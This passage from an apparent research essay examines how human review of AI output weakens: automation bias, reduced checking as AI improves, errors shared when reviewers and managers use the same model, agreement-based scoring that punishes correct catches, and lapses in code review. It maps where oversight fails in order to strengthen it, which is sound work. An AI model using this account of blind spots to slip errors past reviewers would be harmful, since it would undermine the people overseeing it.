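| 95% | 16% | 0.9% | 81% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% | 76% |

As the AI improves, the joint result first gets worse and then better, and Dell'Acqua argues that this U-shape holds generally in the model. The share of the AI's mistakes that the recruiter catches falls with each row of the table. Very good AI can therefore make the final decisions safer while making the human check less effective.

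In this model, checking has stopped being worth the effort to the recruiter, though it may still be worth it to the employer. If a correct decision mattered twice as much to the recruiter relative to the effort of checking, wrong decisions with the 85 percent AI would fall from 1.6 to 0.6 percent. The reviewer's manager can influence how much a correct decision matters to the reviewer, and anything that makes a reviewer care less about getting a decision right leads to more wrong decisions.

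The model depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the AI's score accurately reflects how sure it should be, which lets the recruiter check the doubtful cases and skip the rest. A grader that is equally confident about everything would not help a reviewer choose what to check. The second is that a check always reveals the truth, so distrusting the AI can never hurt. Real experts can be wrong to distrust it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and did no better with them on average.

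### The recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the model on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job. They had to judge only the candidates' mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from test scores. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Some got no AI advice, while others got advice from an AI that was right about 75 percent, 85 percent or virtually all of the time, and they knew how accurate their AI was. The figures below come from his regressions, which cover the last 32 applications.

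| AI advice | Correct decisions | Seconds per application | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 | – |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 | 53% |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 | 74% |
| Virtually perfect | 84.8% | 19 | 85% |

There is fairly strong evidence that better AI reduced recruiters' attention, but weaker evidence that it worsened the decisions they made with it. Recruiters whose AI was 85 percent accurate spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those whose AI was 75 percent accurate, although they clicked on about as much information. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, those with the less accurate AI did better, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

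Recruiters using the AI that was 85 percent accurate lost more accuracy by overruling good advice than by accepting bad advice, so "falling asleep" is also an odd description of their mistakes. A recruiter who followed every recommendation would have been right 85 percent of the time.

For oversight, a more useful measure is how many of the AI's mistakes the recruiters caught. We can estimate this roughly from how often they followed the AI and how often they were right. They overturned about half of the 85 percent AI's mistakes and nearly all of the 75 percent AI's. The second figure seems too high for people who misjudged 28 percent of applications without help, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the direction of the difference agrees with the model. Recruiters with the worse AI also overturned more of its correct recommendations, which is why their overall accuracy was barely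 higher.

### Looking without seeing

When recruiters relaxed, it showed in the time they spent. But *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) found a case where people missed more without any visible drop in effort. The paper studied social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a team than alone.

In one experiment, 42 students spent about 90 minutes searching 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Some worked alone. Others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and they saw its marks on the defects. The marks were scripted to be perfect for the first three quarters of the session and then to miss five defects.

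Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, and students working alone found 4.2. The images were blurred except where a student moved the mouse, so Cymek and colleagues could measure how much of each board the students looked at and for how long. Neither measure differed detectably between the groups, and both groups said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that students working after the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw.

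The result is less certain than it sounds. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The students who inspected after the robot had also just seen 72 defects in a row marked correctly, so they had good reason to expect no unmarked defects. The experiment had no group that inspected after a human, so it can't show whether people loaf more when they follow a machine than when they follow a colleague.

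Whether people loaf when they work behind a human partner seems to depend on how good that partner is. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier research found no loafing behind a moderately reliable partner, and a poor partner can make people try harder. Similarly, the recruiters spent longest on applications when their AI was worst.

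If the same thing happened at the bank, its software would not help anyone notice, because a reviewer could scroll through every draft and spend two minutes on each without reading any of them properly.

### Checking language models and other recent AI

Most of this research used simple aids that announced an event or marked a spot. A language model produces fluent text, in which mistakes can look just like the rest. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which management consultants who blindly followed a language model on tasks beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. A reviewer who did the same would still be formally responsible, but *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* (Tech Policy Press) warns that such oversight is too superficial to be a real safeguard.

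Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined small-business loans that a lender's officers decided on after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used "soft" information, such as impressions that don't fit into a database. They added less when they were mentally tired, when they were averse to algorithms, or when their own interests diverged from the company's. These results suggest that too much distrust and too little energy make a reviewer less useful, though loan records can't establish causes as firmly as an experiment can.

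Language models have also improved quickly since the consultants' experiment, so a reviewer today may go much longer without finding a mistake. In Dell'Acqua's model, people stop checking when they rarely find mistakes.

### When AI gets the credit

AI can also discourage people from adding anything of their own. Nikolova and colleagues asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to rate the same three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Half read that AI marketing software had written the slogans, and the other half read that a marketing professional had. At the end, participants could suggest their own slogan.

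About 26 percent of all participants did so. The AI label lowered the share by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13 percent. It also made the task seem slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. Participants rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive when they thought AI had written them, so they saw more room for improvement but were less willing to improve them.

Most of the drop came from the Netherlands, where the label lowered contributions by four to five percentage points. In the United States the drop was less than one point and not significant. The difference between the countries could be chance, so the pooled figure is a reasonable summary, but it doesn't show that the effect appeared in both. By contrast, Nikolova and colleagues cite an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which people who thought AI had written a short story transcribed 19 percent more words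 in a follow-up task, although only those who had chosen to continue did that task.

This experiment is about who gets credit for the work, not about supervision. Nobody evaluated or paid the participants according to their slogans, and the AI had no authority over them. Its 13 percent therefore shouldn't be added to the roughly 20 percent drop in advice that Granulo and colleagues found when an algorithm guided and evaluated workers. But both effects could occur at the bank, where a reviewer might put less effort into improving a draft because an AI wrote it, and less still because an AI will score the result.

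Writing optional slogans is also rather different from catching errors. A reviewer may see no point in polishing a machine's prose but still take pride in catching its mistakes. Nikolova and colleagues thought either reaction was possible and did not predict a direction.

### Reminders and reasons

The easiest remedy is to remind people to check. Skitka tried this in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs on the same kind of flight task. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Some had learned in training that they must verify each instruction, while others had learned about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them.

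The word "Verify" made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Learning about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission to 2.6 out of a possible six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. No kind of training reduced errors of omission, and neither did adding a second crew member. That is discouraging for the bank, where the most worrying mistakes are those that the grader does not flag.

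More recent attempts haven't clearly done better. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes the success of earlier countermeasures as limited or mixed.

Giving people something specific to question looks more promising. In the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which loan officers reviewed an accurate algorithm's recommendations. Lu explains that the experiment varied whether officers could see the algorithm's main reasons, although the article says that they decided better when encouraged to evaluate the AI critically. Officers who saw the reasons did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they became better at choosing which recommendations to overrule, especially when the reasons seemed to contradict each other.

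Working with the algorithm in this way reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. Lu also found that too much disagreement made decisions worse, so a general instruction to be sceptical could backfire. The interview gives no effect sizes. *1 + 1 > 2?*, a related field experiment by Lu and Zhang at an Asian microloan company, found that evaluators made better decisions when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations.

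The bank's grader could do something similar by showing which fee schedule it used. A reviewer who saw last year's date beside the word "acceptable" would have a reason to stop and check without being reminded.

### Planted errors

In airport security, software inserts fictional images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and screeners learn whether they caught them. Real weapons are so rare that a screener could otherwise go weeks without finding one. The planted images also let supervisors measure detection.

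Planted errors directly address the problem in Dell'Acqua's model because they make a check more likely to find something. If the bank adds ten planted errors to the two or three real ones in a shift, about one draft in twenty contains an error, and a careful check is five times as likely to find one. The students in Cymek and colleagues' study might have stayed more alert if the robot had missed an occasional defect from the start.

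None of the experiments above tested this, and it is hard to test in an airport because nobody knows how many real weapons screeners miss. Skill at catching planted errors may also not carry over to real ones. Reviewers could learn to recognise the bank's planted errors, or search hard for those kinds of error and overlook others. They might also see the planted errors as a sign of distrust, particularly if nobody has explained them.

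An AI manager can write new errors every day, remove them before the drafts go out and tell the reviewer the result within seconds, while a team leader would soon run out of time or ideas.

### Paying for caught errors

Dell'Acqua's model also suggests that reviewers would put in more effort if correct decisions earned a larger reward. The recruiters in his experiment could earn up to $20 extra for accuracy, about half their average hourly rate, but they still spent less time when the AI was better. Since every recruiter was offered the same bonus, the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

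A bonus for each error found would have to be large to keep reviewers checking. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour, a six-minute check costs $3 of working time. If one suspicious draft in twenty is wrong, finding an error takes twenty checks on average, so the reviewer breaks even with a bonus of $60. If the AI improves until only one suspicious draft in a hundred is wrong, the break-even bonus rises to $300.

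Such a bonus would also give reviewers a reason to flag doubtful drafts on the chance of being right, unless the bank penalized false alarms. Worse, if an outdated fee appeared in fifty drafts, a reviewer who flagged each one without telling the maintenance team would earn fifty bonuses, while a reviewer who told the team after the first would earn only one. The bank would have to pay more for reporting the cause of an error than for catching each instance of it.

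A broader measure of quality may be safer. Chen and colleagues found that officers' soft information was worth more when the lender evaluated them on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved. A lender eventually learns how good a loan was, because the borrower repays or defaults. But a bank may never discover a wrong fee in a letter, so it would need audits or planted errors before it could pay for quality.

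### Having to explain a decision

In this research, accountability means expecting to justify one's decisions to someone. Unlike pay, it need not involve a reward or penalty. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people have to account for therefore matters, since a reviewer who must explain only why a shift was slow has no added reason to look up a fee.

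A smaller experiment also supports holding people accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an automated decision aid. Students whose aid was 60 percent reliable made more identification errors than those whose aid was 80 percent reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

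Professionals may respond less than students to being held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar test with airline pilots in a flight simulator, and making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but that comparison was made after the fact, and those pilots may just have been more careful. Pilots know that their own lives depend on the result, so an interview with a researcher may add little. A reviewer of complaint letters has less at stake and could respond more like the students.

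It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Most of these experiments took no more than a few hours, and the effect may fade as reviewers get used to being called to explain their decisions.

### Having to explain it to software

Accountability to a person may keep reviewers alert, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether accountability to an AI manager works as well. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies of accountability in people's work with automation, and noted that a researcher had been present as an authority figure in past experiments.

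Wilkins had forty participants play a simulation with an automated partner and no researcher moderating. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both players' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. This suggests that expecting to answer to someone can change behavior even when that person is not in the room. But participants who expected an interview had no reason to think software would conduct it. The groups also differed in whether they thought anyone was recording the game.

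People may feel less accountable to an AI than to a person. Xu and colleagues' participants worried less about what an AI supervisor would think of them than about what a human one would, and that worry is probably part of why accountability works. But Dong and colleagues' workers took a personality test about as seriously when an algorithm would judge them as when a researcher would.

The audience's predictability may matter more than whether it is human. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people know about it before they decide and do not know the audience's views. People who know what an evaluator wants can supply it. The bank's reviewer already knows that the software favors speed and agreement, so more accountability to it could produce faster approvals. A language model that picked five drafts at random and asked how the reviewer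 had checked them would be harder to satisfy with a habit than a team leader who always asked the same question.

Researchers could compare four groups of reviewers, telling three of them before each shift that they will have to justify five randomly chosen decisions. The first group would answer to a team leader and the second to an AI interviewer that asks the same questions. The third would also answer to the AI, but would know that the team leader reads the transcript. The fourth would not have to answer to anyone. Researchers would then measure the share of planted errors that each group catches. If the third group did as well as the first, and the second did no better than the fourth, an AI could conduct the interviews, but a person would still have to read the transcripts.

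## Oversight chains in which reviewers and managers both use AI

A team leader who has to read interview transcripts every day may well ask another AI to summarise them. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,002 American desk workers who use AI. About a third of the managers and executives said they trust AI over their own judgment on work decisions, compared with 16.3 percent of other employees. Executives said they check AI output more often than workers do, but they were 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubted.

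A manager's check is useful only if it catches some of what the reviewer missed. If both rely on AI, they may miss the same errors.

### Two checks that miss the same errors

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose the bank's reviewer catches 80 percent of the drafting system's errors, and a team leader who rereads the approved drafts catches half of the rest. Out of 100 errors, 20 get past the reviewer and 10 get past both.

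If the reviewer becomes less careful under an AI manager and their catch rate falls by 13 percent, from 80 percent to 69.6 percent, then 15.2 errors get past both people, about 50 percent more than before, even though the team leader is just as careful. The less committed volunteers in Abel and colleagues' study cut their writing time by about 13 percent, but nobody knows whether a reviewer's catch rate would fall in proportion.

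Next, both of them get the same AI system, which flags 70 of the 100 errors. Because of automation bias, they check drafts it has passed less carefully, so the reviewer catches only 20 percent of the errors it misses and the team leader only 10 percent. The reviewer then catches 76 percent of all errors, and the team leader would catch 73 percent alone on the same drafts. If their misses were unrelated, about 6.5 of the 100 errors (100 × 0.24 × 0.27) would get past both. But the AI misses the same 30 errors both times, so 21.6 get through (30 × 0.8 × 0.9).

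| Who uses AI | Reviewer catches | Team leader catches | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Nobody, and the reviewer is less careful | 69.6% | 50% | 15.2% |
| Both use the same AI | 76% | 73% | 21.6% |
| Nobody, and the errors are harder to spot | 60% | 30% | 28% |
| Only the reviewer | 76% | 30% | 16.8% |

Whether AI improves the chain depends on how well people did without it. If reviewers caught 80 percent of errors and managers caught 50 percent of the rest, sharing an AI more than doubles the number that get through. If they caught only 60 and 30 percent, 28 out of 100 errors would have got through without AI, so using it at both levels is an improvement.

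The last row shows that a team leader who catches only 30 percent of errors unaided catches more of what the reviewer missed than one who catches 73 percent using the reviewer's AI. This assumes that the errors the AI misses are no harder for a person to catch than other errors, which may be too optimistic. But the unaided team leader still does better as long as they catch more than a tenth of the errors the reviewer missed.

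The team leader would also overestimate the share of errors the reviewer catches. When both use the same AI, the reviewer catches 76 errors and the team leader finds only 2.4 more. Based on the errors found, the team leader would conclude that the reviewer catches 97 percent.

Effort matters less in this chain than in the first one. If the reviewer catches 13 percent fewer of the errors the AI misses, the number of errors that get past both people rises only from 21.6 to 22.3. Even if the reviewer approves everything the AI passes, the number rises to 27. A bank that shares one AI across both levels could improve its oversight more by changing that arrangement than by restoring a little lost effort.

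Similar problems arise without AI. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear sites can make the sites less secure, because the guards may share a weakness or leave the work to each other, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. The bank might raise the reviewer's quota because a team leader checks the drafts afterwards. The AI Act requires two people to separately verify certain biometric matches, but this check could be weaker if both people use the same AI.

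### How often different AI systems make the same mistake

The obvious remedy is to give the team leader a different AI. How much this helps depends on how often the two systems miss the same errors, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express with a standard formula:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The correlation ρ is 0 if the misses are unrelated and higher if the two checkers tend to miss the same errors. For the reviewer and team leader who share an AI, ρ is about 0.8.

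Gorbett, Shaham and Jana had 15 openly available models judge whether statements were true. When the researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 across families. If two AI systems in the bank each flagged 70 percent of errors and everything else stayed the same, 11.9 percent would get past both people at the first correlation and 10.4 percent at the second. Both are far better than the 21.6 percent with a single shared model, so a second model helps a good deal, but whether it comes from another family matters much less. The researchers also found that two models accepted the same false statement 9.8 percent of the time within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another way of reading the models, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse than pairs within a family.

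Adding models also has limited value. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine verdicts carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but those people were split on some items, so a "wrong" answer was not always clearly wrong.

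Better models may not stop reviewers and managers from missing the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. But more accurate models also make fewer errors, which can matter more. Two systems that each miss 10 percent of errors, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, would both miss 5.5 percent. Two that each miss 30 percent, with a correlation of 0.26, would both miss 14.5 percent.

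The bank could get more from using several models if it sent every draft they disagree on to a person. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, but a person reviewing the disputed draft might recognize it. Staff would have more drafts to read, many of them disputed only because one model is wrong.

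Comparing models' answers can't reveal an error that every model makes, but checking one model for contradictions sometimes can. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a checker can detect this without knowing which is true. The bank could similarly ask its grader whether the fee in a draft is current and then, separately, whether it is out of date. This would not catch a grader that consistently treats last year's fee as current, because its two wrong answers would agree.

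### When a correct catch counts as a mistake

A shared error can also distort the reviewer's score. The bank has reference answers for only 12 of the 240 drafts in a shift. To score the reviewer on all 240, it could have another AI judge each draft and count the reviewer as correct whenever the two agree.

Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this way of scoring by using one AI model's answers as the answer key for others. The scores were too low for models more accurate than the one that supplied the key, because correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. Less accurate models that shared the key's mistakes scored too high, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied it.

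A reviewer who catches an error that the AI misses is in the same position as the more accurate models. The software would probably mark the catch as a mistake, and reviewers would probably learn to defer to the AI. This is an inference from tests on AI models, and nobody appears to have tested it on human reviewers.

A reviewer could have a strong incentive to defer to the grader even if the scoring AI is a different model. Suppose that each AI misses 30 percent of errors and that their misses have a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel. The scoring AI then misses 57 percent of the errors that the grader missed. Suppose also that the reviewer's doubts about drafts the grader passed are right half the time, and that the scoring AI never objects to a sound draft. Rejecting a doubtful draft then earns the reviewer credit only about 21 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for approving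 it. If the grader and the scoring AI are the same model, rejecting such a draft never earns credit.

The bank might then see agreement scores rise from month to month and conclude that its reviewers were improving.

A human manager might protect the reviewer from an unfair score, though perhaps for the wrong reason. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which 242 experienced managers evaluated a hypothetical employee. About 60 percent used an algorithm's rating when it was high, but only 42 percent did when it was low. Those who rejected low ratings seemed worried about their relationship with the employee rather than flaws in the algorithm. A manager with that motive would protect careless reviewers as well as careful ones.

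When the managers could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback, 63 percent used the low rating. Letting them adjust only the final score did not help. A team leader at the bank could use similar control over the weights to make agreement with the AI count for less, provided they knew why it was a poor measure.

A simpler safeguard is to have a person settle disagreements between the reviewer and the scoring AI. If the reviewer rejects five drafts in a shift that the AI would have passed, a team leader could look at those five without rereading the other 235. But the team leader would have to investigate them without asking the same AI.

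### Hiding the use of AI

The team leader can choose a different AI, or work without one, only if they know what the reviewer used. The bank in the illustration supplies the AI and so knows about it, but many people bring their own and have good reasons not to say so.

Dolan (2026), in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*, describes research by Samuel Meyers and colleagues. In the first study, 392 managers learned how a worker had produced a social media post, without seeing the post. They then chose whether to rely on the worker's report of how long the post took or pay to verify the report. The managers relied on 68 percent of workers who had written the post themselves, 24 percent of those who had used a language model and 11 percent of those who had plagiarised. The penalty for using AI remained when managers used AI tools themselves, but it was no longer statistically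 significant when the organisation had a policy encouraging AI use.

The game may make the loss of trust look larger than it was. A manager earned $1.50 for relying on an honest report, nothing for relying on an exaggerated one and $1.00 for verifying, so relying paid better only if the manager thought the report was more than two-thirds likely to be honest. A manager whose estimate fell from 70 to 60 percent would switch from relying to verifying, even though their opinion of the worker had changed only a little.

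Workers may also lose money by using AI. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies with 3,846 participants, who consistently paid less to workers who used AI. In one scenario, participants offered a graphic designer $47 for an advertisement, but $33 if they had agreed to the designer's request to use AI. The designer expected the work to take about an hour either way. Two of the studies involved real gig workers and real payments. Participants thought that workers who used AI deserved less credit for the result.

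The University of Arizona (2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people in which disclosing AI use lowered trust. Schilke, one of the researchers, says in a second article from the University of Arizona that trust falls even further if someone else reveals it. If exposure lowers trust twice as much as disclosure does, a worker who hides AI use still keeps more trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. A reviewer who reads drafts alone on a screen might reasonably think the chance is much lower than that.

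When workers can't hide their use of AI, they may use it less. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images with advice from an AI. An HR specialist would evaluate them, and the best could return for twice the pay. Some knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they changed their answers to match the AI's.

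Workers in the first group switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases, and their final accuracy was 79.1 percent. Workers in the second group, who were more closely watched, switched in 26.2 percent of cases, and their final accuracy was 76.4 percent. They spent about two seconds longer on their own first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. The visible record made them rely less on the AI but did not make them better at telling its good advice from bad.

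The workers had some reason to worry. When Almog later asked returning workers to evaluate each other, they marked people down slightly more for following three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer, even though evaluators would have earned more by judging only accuracy.

None of these experiments observed a reviewer hiding AI use from a manager, but Almog cites a university survey in which students under-reported their AI use. If a reviewer hides their AI use, a team leader may treat the verdict as an independent human opinion and then consult the same AI for a second opinion. In the illustration, the leader would expect 6.5 percent of errors to get through, but 21.6 percent would.

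Managers can hide their use of AI too, for example by signing AI-written feedback. A reviewer who thinks a person will carefully check every approved draft may feel less need to check carefully themselves.

The bank could record AI use automatically, but Almog's results suggest that reviewers might then ignore useful AI advice in order to look confident. A policy that openly encourages AI use, as in the research by Meyers and colleagues, seems more likely to produce honest reports, but it would also lead more people to rely on the same system.

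### Code review

Software companies already have these chains. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, and someone else normally reviews the change before the company adds it to the product. AI now writes much of the code and does much of the reviewing.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. That number roughly doubled within ten months. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests.

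| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Despite these percentages, people seem to have put in about as much careful review as before, but it covered a smaller share of the code. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the company produced 310 by the end, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The number that got a written comment rose from about 39 to about 65, and the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 99. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

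Oversight can therefore decline without anyone feeling less loyal or less fairly treated. The company measured its success by the number of completed pull requests, which did not reflect the decline.

It is unclear whether more faults got through. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no clear rise in bug fixes after AI-written changes, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and these measures miss faults that emerge slowly. The automated reviewers may also have caught faults that busy people would have overlooked.

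Reviewers still scrutinized AI-written code. AI-written pull requests got about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to completion than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. He et al. found no increase in rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-generated code.

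Other projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for much of it.

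A review submitted under a person's name may still rely heavily on AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices (2026)*, a survey in which almost everyone had used AI for reviewing, 79 percent of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39 and 46 percent used it to draft comments that they then checked, and 13 to 23 percent let it comment on its own. Most developers (89 percent) checked whether AI comments were valid, but that is easier than noticing problems the AI failed to mention. If the AI that wrote the code, the review bot and the human reviewer's assistant all run on similar models, they can all miss the same problem.

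He and colleagues suggest that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go without human review. Judging by the illustration, it may also help to have people review some changes without AI. A company could do this for a small random sample and count the faults that the usual chain had missed.

### People who rate AI models' answers

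AI developers also pay people to judge their models' answers, often by choosing the better of two. The developers use these ratings to test models and train new ones. A model trained on a mistaken rating may repeat the mistake in many conversations, while a reviewer at the bank who approves a wrong fee misinforms one customer.

Developers can also use AI judges, which do this work faster and more cheaply. When Kohli had AI judges choose between pairs of answers, the panel again provided only about two independent votes. Human raters are valuable partly because they may make different mistakes from the models, and they lose some of that value if they consult a similar model.

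It is hard to say how many raters use AI, though some participants in the captioning experiment by Almog, Lippman and Martin seemed to use outside tools. Raters who earn a fixed amount per answer have a reason to use AI, because it lets them finish sooner. They also have a reason to hide it, since an employer that wanted an AI's opinion could have bought it directly for much less.

Employers can monitor raters by comparing some of their answers with trusted answers the raters can't see, as Qure.ai does. This is a good way to check whether raters are being careful, as long as people worked out the trusted answers without AI. But a rater who copies an AI's answers will pass whenever the AI is right, so the test needs some questions that AI models get wrong.

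Scoring raters by their agreement with an AI judge would be riskier. Besides teaching raters to defer, it could change who stays in the job. Suppose half of 100 raters carefully correct the AI's mistakes and the other half follow it. If the careful raters score lowest and the employer drops the 20 lowest scorers each month without replacing them, only ten of the remaining 60 will be careful after two months, even though no rater has changed their behaviour. This, too, is an inference rather than a study finding.

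Almog's study of freelancers is the closest case that measures how an employer's way of monitoring people affects the accuracy of their judgments. The freelancers had experience in data annotation and believed they were working for an AI company. Showing the evaluator how often they followed the AI lowered their accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. Telling them that the evaluator already knew about their strong record did not prevent the drop.

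But a person evaluated all the freelancers, and their task was labelling images, so the experiment can't show what happens when software supervises people who judge AI models' answers. No published study appears to have measured that. Researchers could test it by adapting the four-week reviewer experiment, replacing the planted errors with answer pairs that experts had judged without AI, including some that AI judges get wrong.
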